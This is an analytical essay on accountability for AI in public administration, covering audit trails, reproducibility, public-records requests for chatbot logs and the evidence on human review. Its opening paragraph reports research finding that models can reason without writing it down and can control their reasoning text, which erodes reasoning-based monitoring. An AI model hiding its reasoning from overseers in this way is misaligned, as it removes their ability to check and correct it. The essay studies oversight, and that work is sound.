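Findings from late 2026 suggest that offices shouldn't count on a model's reasoning text, which it writes while working through a problem, as a better source than an explanation composed for the reader. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better initial training improves a model's ability to reason without writing its reasoning down, and that later training can increase its control over what it does write. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning text as they grow more capable. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI),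 a government body that tests models before release, reached a similar view in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than AISI had anticipated. Both organisations are mainly worried about AI agents doing harm, but an office that filed the reasoning text as its explanation would depend on the same properties.

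### When the old logic was secret too

The applicant's lawyer in the example can see the formula, but many real people never could. In 2013 a Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison for offences involving a car used in a drive-by shooting. The judge referred to his score from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending from a questionnaire and a criminal record. Its maker, Northpointe, treated the weights as a trade secret, so Loomis could dispute the equivalents of *a* and *b* in the two-factor formula but could not see the equivalents of 0.8 and 0.5. He argued that this violated his right to due process. In *State v. Loomis* (2016) the Wisconsin Supreme Court disagreed, partly because he could check the answers that went into the score and the judge had other grounds for the sentence. The court did require a written warning to future judges that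 the company's secrecy prevented disclosure of how the score weighed its factors.

This is a serious objection to nostalgia for specialized tools, and an office that replaces something like COMPAS loses much less transparency than the benefits office does. But Northpointe's secrecy was a commercial choice. A court could have ordered the company to hand over the weights, or the state could have demanded them before buying. The task didn't require a complicated tool either. In 2018 the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid showed that a formula using only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS. A court order would achieve much less with a general-purpose model, because its weights are not readable.

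Canada's visa system shows that readable logic can do little for the people affected, even when a government deliberately chooses it. The immigration department uses a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, to sort temporary visa applications into categories. In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined the department's published impact assessment and a review by the National Research Council. The reviewers suggested trying more complex models, such as neural networks, but the department kept the tree because it was easier to explain.

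Applicants got little benefit from that. The assessment gives few details about which facts the tree uses or how it defines its categories, and it repeatedly notes that documents on matters such as bias testing are not public. Only nine of its 65 questions on risk require a written explanation. Das and colleagues also collected posts from five Reddit forums where applicants compare refusals and guess at the criteria. One wrote that an officer had refused a friend a transit visa for a four-hour layover because of insufficient funds, although the friend reported having C$1,500 for the stay.

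The Reddit posts are limited evidence about the algorithm. The tree can approve an applicant's eligibility but can't refuse anyone, so officers who don't see the tree's rules wrote all the refusals that people were puzzling over. The posters also aren't a representative sample of applicants. The impact assessment is stronger evidence because it shows that a government reviewer can read a system while the public sees almost none of its logic.

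Defenders of general-purpose models can reply that such a model would serve this man better. Few people can use a regression weight or a decision tree, but a chatbot could tell him in his own language which amount was too low and what evidence to send next time. Rystrøm and colleagues distinguish transparency, which opens the logic of decisions to public scrutiny, from explainability, which gives the people affected reasons they can use to contest a decision. A general-purpose model might improve explainability even as it damages transparency.

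A model's plain-language explanation can help, particularly for people who now receive a form letter. But an explanation that is easy to understand and wrong can be worse than none, because the applicant may use her one appeal on the wrong point. Explanations work best when they give reasons she can check. She can check whether her March payslip is missing, but if the model writes that her circumstances "appear inconsistent overall", she has nothing specific to contest.

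### What registers and vendors disclose

Someone who can't inspect a system directly may still be able to look it up in a public register of government AI. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) compared 8,368 records from registers and inventories covering 72 countries, and sorted their contents into 23 kinds of field. Every register had fields for a system's name and the organisation responsible, and most also had fields for a description, the type of technology and the stage of use. Fields that would help someone challenge a decision were rare. Only the American inventory had one for appeals, only the American and Dutch ones covered risks, and only the French and Dutch ones gave a legal basis.

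Agencies also leave fields empty. The American inventory had 21 of the 23 kinds of field, but on average agencies had filled in only 54.9% of the entries. Argentina's was complete but had five fields. A register also may not list every system in use. The UK's register had 133 records and a European collection had 135 for the UK, but Das and Guha could match only six records across the two, though differences in naming may have hidden some matches.

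One of the 23 kinds of field covers whether the source code is available. For the scoring tool, this field could lead the lawyer to the formula. For the chatbot, the office's code would show how it builds and sends the prompt, but not how the file's contents affect the model's output.

Vendors could fill some of these gaps, and American state and local governments have tried asking them to. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 public bodies, has a FactSheet with 23 open-ended questions for companies that sell AI to governments. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) scored 39 completed FactSheets on a three-point scale and drew on interviews with 19 vendors and officials. Vendors were best at describing what their product was for, and 16 of the 39 FactSheets got the top score for this. On training data, 22 got the lowest score, and one vendor wrote only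 that its data had been "collected with proprietary methods".

Of the same 39 FactSheets, 21 gave no performance results, and 18 of those mentioned a measure such as accuracy without giving a number. The figures that vendors did report were hard to interpret. A benefits office that reads "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" can't tell what the questions were or whether they resembled its own cases.

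Some of this is marketing, because vendors use the coalition's searchable list of FactSheets to advertise. Some buyers also don't press for more detail. One official told the researchers, "I don't care about the programming". But vendors also described two obstacles that a better form wouldn't remove. Those who build on another company's model can't see its training data, so they can't disclose it. They also regard their prompts as trade secrets and fear that competitors could obtain them through public records requests.

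The second obstacle can prevent an office with a general-purpose model from publishing the system prompt, which is the most useful disclosure it can make. An office that writes its own prompt can publish it, but if the office buys a finished product, the vendor may keep the prompt secret, just as Northpointe kept its weights secret. The applicant would then be unable to see the instructions given to a model that nobody can read.

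A register might not reveal which model an office uses. When an office replaces its scoring tool with a chatbot, the type of technology changes, so the swap should be visible if the office updates its entry. A switch from one general-purpose model to another is easier to miss. The groups of fields that Das and Guha list don't include the underlying model's name or version, but they left out fields found in only one register. The UK's reporting standard does have fields for both. Some of the people Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed suggested adding a standard list of common models to the FactSheet.

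The American inventory records the vendor, so it can show when an agency that buys directly from a model's provider changes provider. If the agency buys from a contractor whose product runs on another company's model, the contractor can switch models while the vendor's name stays the same. Every field in the entry can also remain accurate after a provider updates a model without renaming it.

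## Audit trails: what must be recorded and whether a case can be replayed

If the office stores the exact model version that handled a case, the case record can show an update that a public register misses. A short record was enough for the scoring tool because the tool stayed fixed. A general-purpose model's answer depends on far more, so its record has to be longer.

| Part of the record | Scoring tool | General-purpose model |
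|---|---|---|
| Input | Twelve facts | The full prompt, including the application's text and any earlier messages |
| Instructions | Version of the weights | The system prompt, word for word |
| Model | Covered by the version of the weights | The exact version, because a product name can cover several |
| Settings | None | Those that affect the output, such as how much randomness the software allows |
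| Documents looked up | None | The retrieved pages as they read that day |
| Actions | None | Every database query or other step, in order, with its result |
| Output | The score | The raw answer, before anyone edits it |
| Human part | The supervisor's approval | The approval and every edit, with a name and a time |

Suppose a refusal letter from the benefits office wrongly claims that the applicant hid a job. The caseworker may have pasted in the wrong file, the model may have misread the file, a query to a wage database may have returned someone else's earnings, or a supervisor may have added the claim. Each of these errors needs a different remedy, but an auditor can't tell from the letter alone which one occurred.

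Under Washington State's guidance for its employees, AI-generated content should carry the name of the model, the exact prompt and the name of the person who reviewed it, according to Sanford (2025) in *As Washington state government officials embrace AI, policies are still catching up*. That record would still lack the system prompt, the retrieved documents and the raw answer. Cities in the state also don't seem to follow the guidance. Sanford (2025), in *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work*, found no such disclosure in any of the city records he reviewed.

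### Why the same prompt can give different answers

A language model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words). It calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software picks one according to a setting called temperature. When the temperature is above zero, the software picks at random, favoring more likely tokens, so two runs of the same prompt can differ by design. At zero, it always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt should produce the same answer every time.

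Replaying a case may not reproduce the original output. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out that even at temperature zero, a prompt can produce different text depending on whether the server processes it alone or with others.

Rounding can make a model give different answers to the same input. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. On a calculator that keeps three digits, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because 100.4 rounds to 100 each time. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. A model performs a huge number of such additions for every token. Providers usually process many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that researchers at the AI company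 Thinking Machines Lab identified this as a major cause of varying answers. An applicant's result can therefore depend on how many other people were using the provider's servers at the time.

Reusing saved calculations can have the same effect. If every request from the benefits office begins with the same standing instruction, the server can store its calculations for that part and reuse them. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) isolated this cause by sending requests one at a time to rule out batching. Answers repeated token for token when the store was off, but the same request could get a different answer when it was on.

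These numerical differences are tiny, so they matter most when two tokens are almost equally likely. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the variation across several models and types of chip and found it negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8. An applicant with a clear case will probably get the same verdict each time, but a borderline applicant may not. One changed token can also change the rest of the paragraph, because the model builds on what it has already written.

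The effects on test scores can be large. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites experiments by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy at temperature zero changed by double-digit percentages between runs of the same test. *Same Request, Different Answer* cites another study in which scores shifted by up to 16.6 points when researchers changed only the software that runs the model. These are high figures from benchmarks, and a benefits office would have to measure how often its own results change. Still, an office that hosts an open-weight model has good reason to record the version of its serving software too.

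With a commercial model, the office can't see most of this. According to *Stochastic CHAOS*, OpenAI warns customers that identical requests can give slightly different outputs over time, and offers a fingerprint code to help them track such changes. Storing that code with each case costs almost nothing.

### What a replay can still show

Suppose the office finds that its chatbot, given the same file again, reaches the same decision 95% of the time. If each run is independent, three replays will all match the record about 86% of the time (0.95³). In the other 14% of cases, at least one replay will differ from the record even though nobody has changed it. With the scoring tool, a single mismatch proved that someone had changed the record or the software.

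Suppose an auditor replays 1,000 cases once each, and someone has altered 10 of the records. Even if all 10 altered records fail to match, about 50 of the 990 unaltered ones will too. Only about one mismatch in six comes from an altered record, so an official accused of tampering could reasonably say the model caused the mismatch.

The 95% figure may also hide large differences between applicants. The model might decide 90% of cases the same way every time and the other 10% at random with even odds, which also averages out at 95%. For an applicant in that 10%, the chance that three replays all match the record is one in eight.

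An auditor can learn more by replaying a disputed case many times. If 100 replays split 52 to 48, the recorded decision is plausible, but the applicant learns that chance decided her case, which seems a good ground for appeal. If none of the 100 replays gives the recorded decision, something has probably changed, because a model that gave that decision even 3% of the time would have less than a 5% chance of never repeating it. To work out whether the change was in the record, the model, the prompt or a retrieved page, the auditor needs the full record and a provider that still offers the old version of the model.

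Replay is therefore a poor way to detect tampering. A better way is for the office to compute a hash of the record when it makes a decision and send the hash to an outside auditor. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character of the record. Recomputing it later shows whether the record has changed since the decision, but not whether it was complete to begin with.

An office can also make its model's answers exactly repeatable. Engineers can make a server add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch, but this slows it down. In a test that *LLM-42* (2026) describes, adding one request that needed a repeatable answer cut the whole batch's speed by 56%. That is a serious problem for a company serving millions of people. It matters much less to a benefits office with its own open-weight model, which could process a few hundred files overnight, one at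 a time and with the store of saved calculations switched off. Exact repetition would make the record checkable, but a borderline decision would be just as arbitrary, even if every rerun gave the same result.

### Draft One and the missing first draft

Some vendors have chosen not to keep the raw output. Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, sells Draft One, which uses a version of ChatGPT to turn the audio from an officer's camera into a draft police report. Draft One took over work from officers rather than from a specialized AI system, but its missing audit trail is unusually well documented.

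The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2025), a digital rights group, investigated the product through public records requests and Axon's manuals. It found that the officer edited the draft, signed a statement that she had reviewed it, and pasted the text into her report. The original disappeared when she closed the window. An Axon product manager told a panel that the deletion was "by design", because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors.

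The logs recorded that an officer had requested a draft and signed the statement, but little else. If the finished report described a "threatening gesture", nobody could tell afterwards whether the officer had reported it or the model had inferred it from the audio. Some departments couldn't tell which of their reports had started as AI drafts. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they had no way to list them. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000, but only because it required such reports to include a disclosure that staff could search for.

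Another Axon employee compared Draft One to a word processor, since nobody expects an officer to save every version of a report she types. The comparison fails because a company's software writes the first draft, and that draft is the best evidence of what the software does. Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026) recounts that a draft in Heber City, Utah, stated that an officer had turned into a frog, because the camera had picked up *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background. Anyone would catch that mistake, but to learn how often officers miss subtler ones, a department would have to compare drafts with final reports.

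Stanley (2026), in *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, adds deliberate omission to the reasons for keeping drafts. A company that sells police equipment has an interest in how reports describe that equipment, and could train its model to leave out unflattering details. Stanley is warning about an incentive, but a department that deleted its drafts would struggle to detect the practice if it began.

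California's *Penal Code section 13663*, in force since January 2026, requires a police report written partly or wholly with AI to say so and name the program. The officer must sign to confirm that the facts are true. The agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and which footage was used. Public defenders supported the bill because police narratives too often "become the default truth", as Kate Chatfield of their state association said in a State Senate press release.

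The law requires only part of an adequate record, omitting the prompt, the model's version and its settings. It also provides that a draft is not the officer's statement, which presumably makes it harder for a defence lawyer to argue that a difference between the draft and the report shows the officer changed her story.

Axon responded with a feature that stores original drafts, which it scheduled for December 2025. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), revised in May, explains that the feature is off by default so that departments can update their policies first. Departments can also have drafts deleted along with the footage they came from. Axon advises against this where reports have to be kept longer than the footage, as they may in California. A Californian department therefore has to turn on draft storage and may have to leave this deletion setting off.

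A larger gap is that Axon doesn't store the extra details an officer can now type or dictate before Draft One writes a draft. The software works these details into the draft, but the log shows only that the officer supplied some. If the saved draft mentions a threatening gesture, the words could again have come from the officer or from the model, which is the uncertainty the law was meant to remove. Where a department allows it, an officer can even produce a draft from dictation alone, with no footage to check it against.

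Other parts of the audit trail are better. The guide describes a department-wide report on Draft One use, which answers one of EFF's complaints. Draft One is blocked by default for felonies and arrests, and the log shows when an officer is blocked, changes the incident details and then gets a draft. Without a log of each attempt, a supervisor would see only an ordinary report about a minor offence.

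Police are still interested in these tools. Earlier in 2026, San Diego's police department had a policy against writing reports with AI, but in July it asked companies for information about a tool that would do so. The estimated contract value was $500,000 to $3 million (Mcwhinney, 2026, *San Diego Police Department Is Weighing Using AI to Write Police Reports*).

### Chat logs as public records

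Ordinary chatbots often keep conversations, and journalists have started asking for them. In January 2025 someone requested the full ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary. His department refused, saying that the account mixed personal and official conversations and that separating them in the full export, which included a file of technical metadata, would cost more than the £600 limit for a request (DSIT, *Export of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history*, 2025). It suggested asking only for the text of his official prompts and the replies, which it released in March (DSIT, *Plain text copy of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history*, 2025). City AM's *Tech secretary Peter Kyle asks ChatGPT about UK businesses, AI and podcasts* reported that Kyle had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on.

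The contents were harmless, but the case was useful because the department accepted that it held the official conversations even though they were mixed with private ones. A separate work account would have avoided most of the expense.

In Washington State, Sanford asked nearly a dozen cities for two years of ChatGPT logs and received thousands of pages, mostly from Bellingham and Everett. Some logs reflect well on the staff. When ChatGPT summarized 29 public comments on Everett's development plan as worried about rapid growth, an employee objected that the comments mostly supported more housing. The log recorded this check, which the finished plan could not have shown.

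Another log led to an investigation. A Bellingham employee preparing a tender for billing software asked ChatGPT for requirements that would "favor" VertexOne and for one that would exclude its rival "without explicitly saying so". KNKX's *Bellingham staffer asked ChatGPT to ‘exclude’ vendor from city contract* (2026) found that at least 16 of the tender's 350 requirements matched ChatGPT's text word for word. VertexOne won the $2.7 million contract with a bid about $1 million above the rival's. KNKX couldn't establish whether the wording had affected the result, and the selection committee strongly preferred VertexOne. The published requirements looked neutral, and a procurement lawyer told the station that such cases usually come to light through a whistleblower, but here the prompts showed the intention.

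These logs survived partly by luck. Several end with an employee asking ChatGPT how to export a chat history, which suggests the cities relied on staff to hand over their own conversations. Bellingham's mayor, Kim Lund, had used both ChatGPT and Claude for work, but her conversations were missing because she hadn't logged in. She told Sanford that the work was "transitory" and that she now makes sure to log in. Staff who use personal accounts create a similar problem, since the institution can't search those accounts and may not know they exist.

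Retention guidance is meant to close this gap. *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*, from the UK's information regulator, the ICO, confirms that prompts and outputs from work use are subject to information requests if the authority holds them. Staff should move official material from the chatbot to the authority's own records system, with a set retention period. Under the US National Archives' guidance, a chatbot assessment that an agency relies on to refuse a benefit would probably count as a federal record.

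Freedom of information law gives institutions an incentive to store less, though, because it covers only records that exist. Axon's product manager promoted having less to disclose as an advantage. Only a separate duty to keep the record, such as California's or the logging duty in the EU's AI Act, removes that incentive.

### Privacy and cost

Fuller logs contain more private information. Records officers in Washington had to redact details of an open police investigation, employees' performance reviews, and code that Bellingham used to track homeless encampments. A benefits office that stored every prompt would hold a second copy of each applicant's financial information and perhaps medical history. Staff also asked ChatGPT how to support a colleague with ADHD, and they might stop asking such questions if they expected a reporter to read them.

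These are good reasons to limit who can open the logs and how long the city keeps them, but weaker reasons not to keep logs at all. Once an employee has pasted confidential data into an outside company's chatbot, that company has the data, and deleting the city's copy of the conversation mainly destroys the evidence of the disclosure.

Storing the logs is cheap. An application of 10,000 words, together with the instructions and the answer, is roughly 100 kilobytes of plain text, so 100,000 applications a year would need about 10 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. The main expense is the staff time needed to secure, search and redact the logs, as Kyle's department found.

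A reasonable compromise is to store every work conversation automatically for a limited period, and to keep those that contributed to a decision or a contract for as long as the case file. Users alone shouldn't decide what to keep, because an employee who writes a tender to shut out a bidder could then classify the prompts as transitory.

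## Human sign-off: when approval is a real check

An audit trail can show when a supervisor approved a refusal, but not whether she opened the file first. Her approval works as a check only if she would probably have stopped a wrong refusal. To do that, she needs enough time, information that doesn't come from the model, the authority to withhold approval, and a clear definition of what she is approving. All of these are harder to provide when she is checking a fluent draft rather than a score.

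### What a reviewer needs

The Superior Court of Los Angeles County shows how limited human review is when reviewers are short of time, even when no AI is involved. When someone sued over a debt never responds, the creditor can ask for a default judgment, and the court's staff review as many as 30,000 of these requests a year. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) estimates that staff spend about four minutes on each one, checking more than a dozen legal requirements in a file that averages 55 pages. The court granted all 92 requests in the researchers' sample, including six with a defect that should have prevented judgment.

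A reviewer who has four minutes can read a score in a second and spend nearly all of the remaining time on the file. If the reviewer must instead read a thousand-word draft, that alone takes about four minutes and leaves little or no time for the file.

The supervisor also has to learn about the case from a source other than the model's text. If she sees only a high score, such as 17, she must open the file to find the reason for it. A draft already recounts the applicant's circumstances, so she can approve it without opening the file. If the draft ignores a letter explaining a gap in employment, nothing on the page will look wrong. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, separates such errors of omission from errors of commission, such as an invented court case, which a reviewer can look up. A reviewer can find an omission only by redoing the work. Misreadings fall between the two.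 A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) described legal research tools that cite real cases for principles the cases don't contain, which a reader discovers only by reading the case.

Authority to refuse depends partly on how much work a refusal creates. A supervisor can overrule a score by ticking a box, but if she rejects a draft, someone has to write another one. The problem is worse in an office that counts cases closed per day, because each rejection lowers her own count.

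A reviewer can accept or reject a score or a flag as a single claim, but one signature on a draft refusal may cover thirty factual claims, an interpretation of the rules and a conclusion. The supervisor may think she is approving only the conclusion, while an appeal judge later treats every sentence as something the office established.

### How a better model can let more errors through

The number of errors that survive review depends on how often the model is wrong and how often reviewers notice:

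errors that get through = outputs × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose an office uses a tool that produces 1,000 outputs, 5% of them wrong, and reviewers catch 60% of the errors. They stop 30 of the 50, and 20 get through. The office then buys a model that is wrong only 3% of the time, but its errors are harder to spot and reviewers catch only 20% of them. In another 1,000 outputs, they stop 6 of the 30 errors, and 24 get through. The numbers are invented, but they show that an office can't judge a replacement by the model's accuracy alone. Reviewers would have to catch at least a third of the new model's errors for the office to do as well as before.

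Reviewers also find it harder to stay alert for rare errors. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites a finding that model-written clinical summaries contained invented material in 1.47% of cases and omissions in 3.45%. A reviewer who reads 20 such summaries a day would encounter invented material about once every three and a half days, so she would have little reason to expect it in any given summary.

Reviewers can also add errors. If they wrongly change 1% of the better model's 970 correct outputs, they create about ten new mistakes, more than the six they caught.

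An error rate of 3% would be optimistic for some public work. On Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026), which tests how well models help people navigate food stamps, the leading model scored 76.93% in October. A benchmark score doesn't measure an office's error rate, but if 23% of outputs were wrong, reviewers who caught 60% of the errors would still miss about 92 per 1,000 outputs.

### How officials treat scores

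Most of the older evidence concerns scores and flags. Ben Green reviewed it in his critique, *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021). Police in London overseeing a live face recognition system believed its matches were correct three times as often as they were. This is automation bias of the kind Citron described in Colorado.

American judges have tended to make a different mistake. In several jurisdictions they often overrode a risk tool's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, which raised detention rates. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Telling these judges to trust the tool less would not have helped. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which Green and Chen gave people pretrial case files with or without a risk score.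 In some conditions, the score widened the racial disparity in their decisions.

Some officials do catch a tool's mistakes. Green acknowledges an evaluation in Allegheny County which found that child welfare staff overrode many of the screening tool's errors. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) cites other field studies in which caseworkers recognised and overrode bad recommendations, or changed what they entered to get a sensible result, as caseworkers in Colorado had.

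The type of participant may explain some of the disagreement. Among the experiments collected in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine found automation bias and four didn't. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they had no stake in, such as guessing whether a stranger would reoffend. When experts did tasks close to their real jobs, the evidence of bias was much weaker or absent. This is a good reason to discount the most alarming laboratory results, but the comparison covers only a few studies, and an expert with four minutes per file may behave more like the online workers.

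### How caseworkers and lawyers treat model output

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative experiment for a benefits office. The researchers recruited 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits that help people apply for benefits. Each caseworker answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about California's food stamp rules. A control group of 31 saw only the questions, and the other 94 also saw a chatbot's suggestion for each one. The researchers had written the suggestions in advance and checked them with experts, so they could set the chatbot's accuracy anywhere from 53% to 100%.

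The control group got 49% right. Caseworkers with the worst chatbots got 57%, and those with the best chatbots, which were right at least 96% of the time, got 76%. Even the worst chatbots helped on average, but caseworkers with the best ones would have scored much higher if they had accepted every suggestion.

On questions where the chatbot could be wrong, unaided caseworkers answered correctly 38% of the time. A wrong suggestion lowered that by 18 points, so they answered correctly despite the chatbot's error only about one time in five, the same low catch rate as in the example above. These questions were mostly hard, so many caseworkers wouldn't have known the answer anyway. But even on the easy ones, where unaided caseworkers got about 75% right, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by roughly two-thirds.

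The caseworkers couldn't tell accurate chatbots from inaccurate ones. The correlation between their chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They reported following about 70% of the suggestions, with no significant difference between accurate and inaccurate chatbots. A supervisor may therefore learn almost nothing about a new tool's reliability by asking her staff.

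Worledge and colleagues got a much better result by changing what the reviewer had to approve. They built an assistant for the Los Angeles court that breaks a default judgment request into separate legal requirements. For each requirement, it recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and gives a short explanation with quotations from the case file. Software has matched these quotations against the original text. For example, a reviewer might see that the last payment was in December 2022, beside the sentence in the complaint that gives the date.

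Sixty-six law students each had 12 real cases to review, with up to ten minutes per case, and half the students used the assistant. Those with the assistant judged requirements 6.0% more accurately and 25.9% faster. They caught most of its mistakes, but accepted some on requirements that unaided students had judged correctly. On six of the seven requirements, they were slightly more accurate than the assistant alone, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The gains were largest when students had to search many pages for one fact, such as the balance when the lender wrote off the debt, for which errors fell by 62%.

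The students were beginners but had more than twice as much time as court staff get, so staff may do better or worse. Each group also missed an important problem, the lack of proper evidence of who owned the debt, in half of the six reviews where it arose. Still, the study is strong evidence that review can work when the model's output consists of small claims, each with evidence that takes less time to check than to find.

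A trial at Colorado's labour department shows why an office shouldn't rely on how much staff like a tool. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) had eight unemployment adjudicators write follow-up questions for claimants and employers, using a language model's drafts in some weeks and working alone in others. The adjudicators produced 788 sets of questions from old cases. Members of the department's quality team then compared pairs of these sets without knowing which had involved the model.

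All eight adjudicators called the tool useful and said they had to edit its drafts. But the quality team found no significant improvement, and the tool saved an average of four seconds. On hard cases, editing took up the time saved on drafting. Still, the model's unedited drafts were probably better than the questions the department had originally sent. The adjudicators working alone also wrote better questions than the originals, perhaps because they were more skilled than average or had no backlog during the trial.

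### Britain's asylum summaries

The Home Office, which decides asylum claims in the UK, uses a language model to summarise interview transcripts that can run to 50 pages or more. In a 2024 pilot, officers with a summary spent 23 minutes (32%) less time on each transcript, according to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). A check on a sample of decisions found similar quality with and without the tool.

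That result doesn't show that officers can catch bad summaries. Specialists had read every summary first and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete, so officers mostly saw good ones. To keep the pilot simple, the designers also left out where in the transcript each statement came from, so an officer who doubted a statement had to search for its source.

The tool went into regular use in April 2026. When asked how the department would keep faulty summaries from reaching caseworkers, the minister Alex Norris (2026) replied in *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, that the tool followed the "human in the loop" principle and that officers must read all the evidence before deciding. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an investigation by the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, found that experts had checked only 0.3% of the summaries generated between April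 and July. Illingworth (2026) reports in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that 45 of 203 checked summaries failed. If those 203 were a random sample, the true failure rate would be between about 17% and 28%.

The specialists in the pilot may have used a different standard, so the rise from 9% doesn't prove that the tool got worse. A failed summary doesn't necessarily lead to a wrong decision either. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) recounts the Home Office's position that trained caseworkers make every decision. But that position conflicts with the department's claim that the tool saves time. Reading the full transcript protects an applicant from a bad summary, and the tool saves time by shortening that reading. Some of the time saving may be harmless, since officers described the summary as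 a refresher on a case they already knew, but nobody has published evidence on how much.

### Does requiring review make things worse?

Green examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful", without defining the word precisely. He argues that nearly all the evidence shows people can't do the job these policies assign them, and that the policies therefore do harm. A tool too unreliable to use alone seems acceptable if an official will check it, so the agency adopts the tool when it should have improved it or given it up.

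The policies also shift blame from leaders to the staff below them. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false face recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". He had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective faced discipline, although the department's leaders had decided to use the system.

Green finds a contradiction in the *Loomis* ruling. The Wisconsin court accepted the COMPAS score partly because the judge would have imposed the same sentence without it. But a score that never changes a sentence is useless, and if it does change sentences, it has to be good enough to justify that influence.

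One reply is that Green compares reviewed tools with an ideal, when the real alternative is an official working alone. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judging, lists experiments in which irrelevant numbers and hindsight swayed professional judges, and studies of asylum and immigration cases in which outcomes varied enormously with the judge. In Gosciak and colleagues' study, caseworkers gave far more correct answers with a good chatbot, which would mean many fewer families getting bad advice. This is a good argument for using such tools but a weaker one for sign-off, because the chatbot could account for the whole improvement even if the caseworkers caught very few of its errors.

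Another reply is that Green's evidence mostly comes from badly designed review. He wrote before ChatGPT, and concluded from the studies then available that explanations don't help people catch errors and can make them trust the system more. The Los Angeles court assistant is a counterexample, because its quotations let a reviewer check the facts without trusting the model's account of its reasoning. Michigan's automatic fraud findings also showed that removing people isn't obviously safer.

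Green would keep human reviewers, but he proposes that an agency publish a written case for each high-stakes tool, including evidence that its form of human review works, and get public approval before using it. Worledge and colleagues' trial is the kind of evidence he asks for, so it undermines his pessimism but supports his proposal. Few institutions have such evidence. Williams found that the rules and guidance on AI in New York's courts repeatedly call for error rates and independent tests that don't exist, and prescribe training, checklists and careful review instead.

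Green is right that an agency shouldn't get credit for a reviewer until it has measured what the reviewer catches, but his claim that people can't oversee algorithms now looks too strong. The main objection to requiring this measurement is the staff time it takes. Colorado had to take adjudicators and quality staff away from a backlog to run its trial, and a small county couldn't do that for every tool. Offices with similar work could share a trial, though each would still need to know whether its own staff had comparable time and authority.

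### Remedies for weak review

Training and warnings are the cheapest remedies and probably the weakest. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted after training and after explicit instructions to verify the machine's output. Gosciak and colleagues add that warnings may also make people distrust correct answers.

Asking reviewers to decide before they see the output has better support. In experiments that Green cites, people used an algorithm's advice better when they made a preliminary decision before seeing it. This is simple with a score, because the supervisor writes "refuse" or "grant" and then looks at the number. With a draft, she would need to record her decision and the fact that mattered most to it, then compare both with the model's text. This protects her independent view but gives up much of the time saved. Deciding first makes even less sense with a summary, because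 an officer who has formed a view from the full transcript hardly needs one. An office could have reviewers decide first in one case in ten, chosen at random, and use those cases to see how often the model and an independent reviewer disagree.

Seeded errors measure the catch rate directly. The office plants outputs it knows are wrong among the real ones, counts how many the reviewers stop, and removes the rest before they reach an applicant. Gosciak and colleagues' prepared wrong answers are a good model, because experts had verified them and they resembled mistakes that chatbots make. If reviewers stop 10 of 50 planted errors, the catch rate is probably between 11% and 33%, which is precise enough to show that sign-off isn't working. The planted errors need to include omissions, or the office will measure only how well reviewers catch errors that are easy to spot. There is much less evidence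 that seeding makes reviewers more careful, so an office should use it mainly as a measurement.

Many offices would find it easier to track how often reviewers override the model. Green notes that European and British guidance treats very frequent agreement as a sign that a decision is really automated. But an override rate can't distinguish good reviewers from bad ones. Suppose two supervisors each review 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, and each changes 30, an override rate of 3%. If the first corrects 30 wrong outputs and the second changes 30 correct ones, the first leaves 20 errors and the second leaves 80. The caseworkers who rejected about 30% of suggestions, whatever the chatbot's quality, would have seemed independent by this measure.

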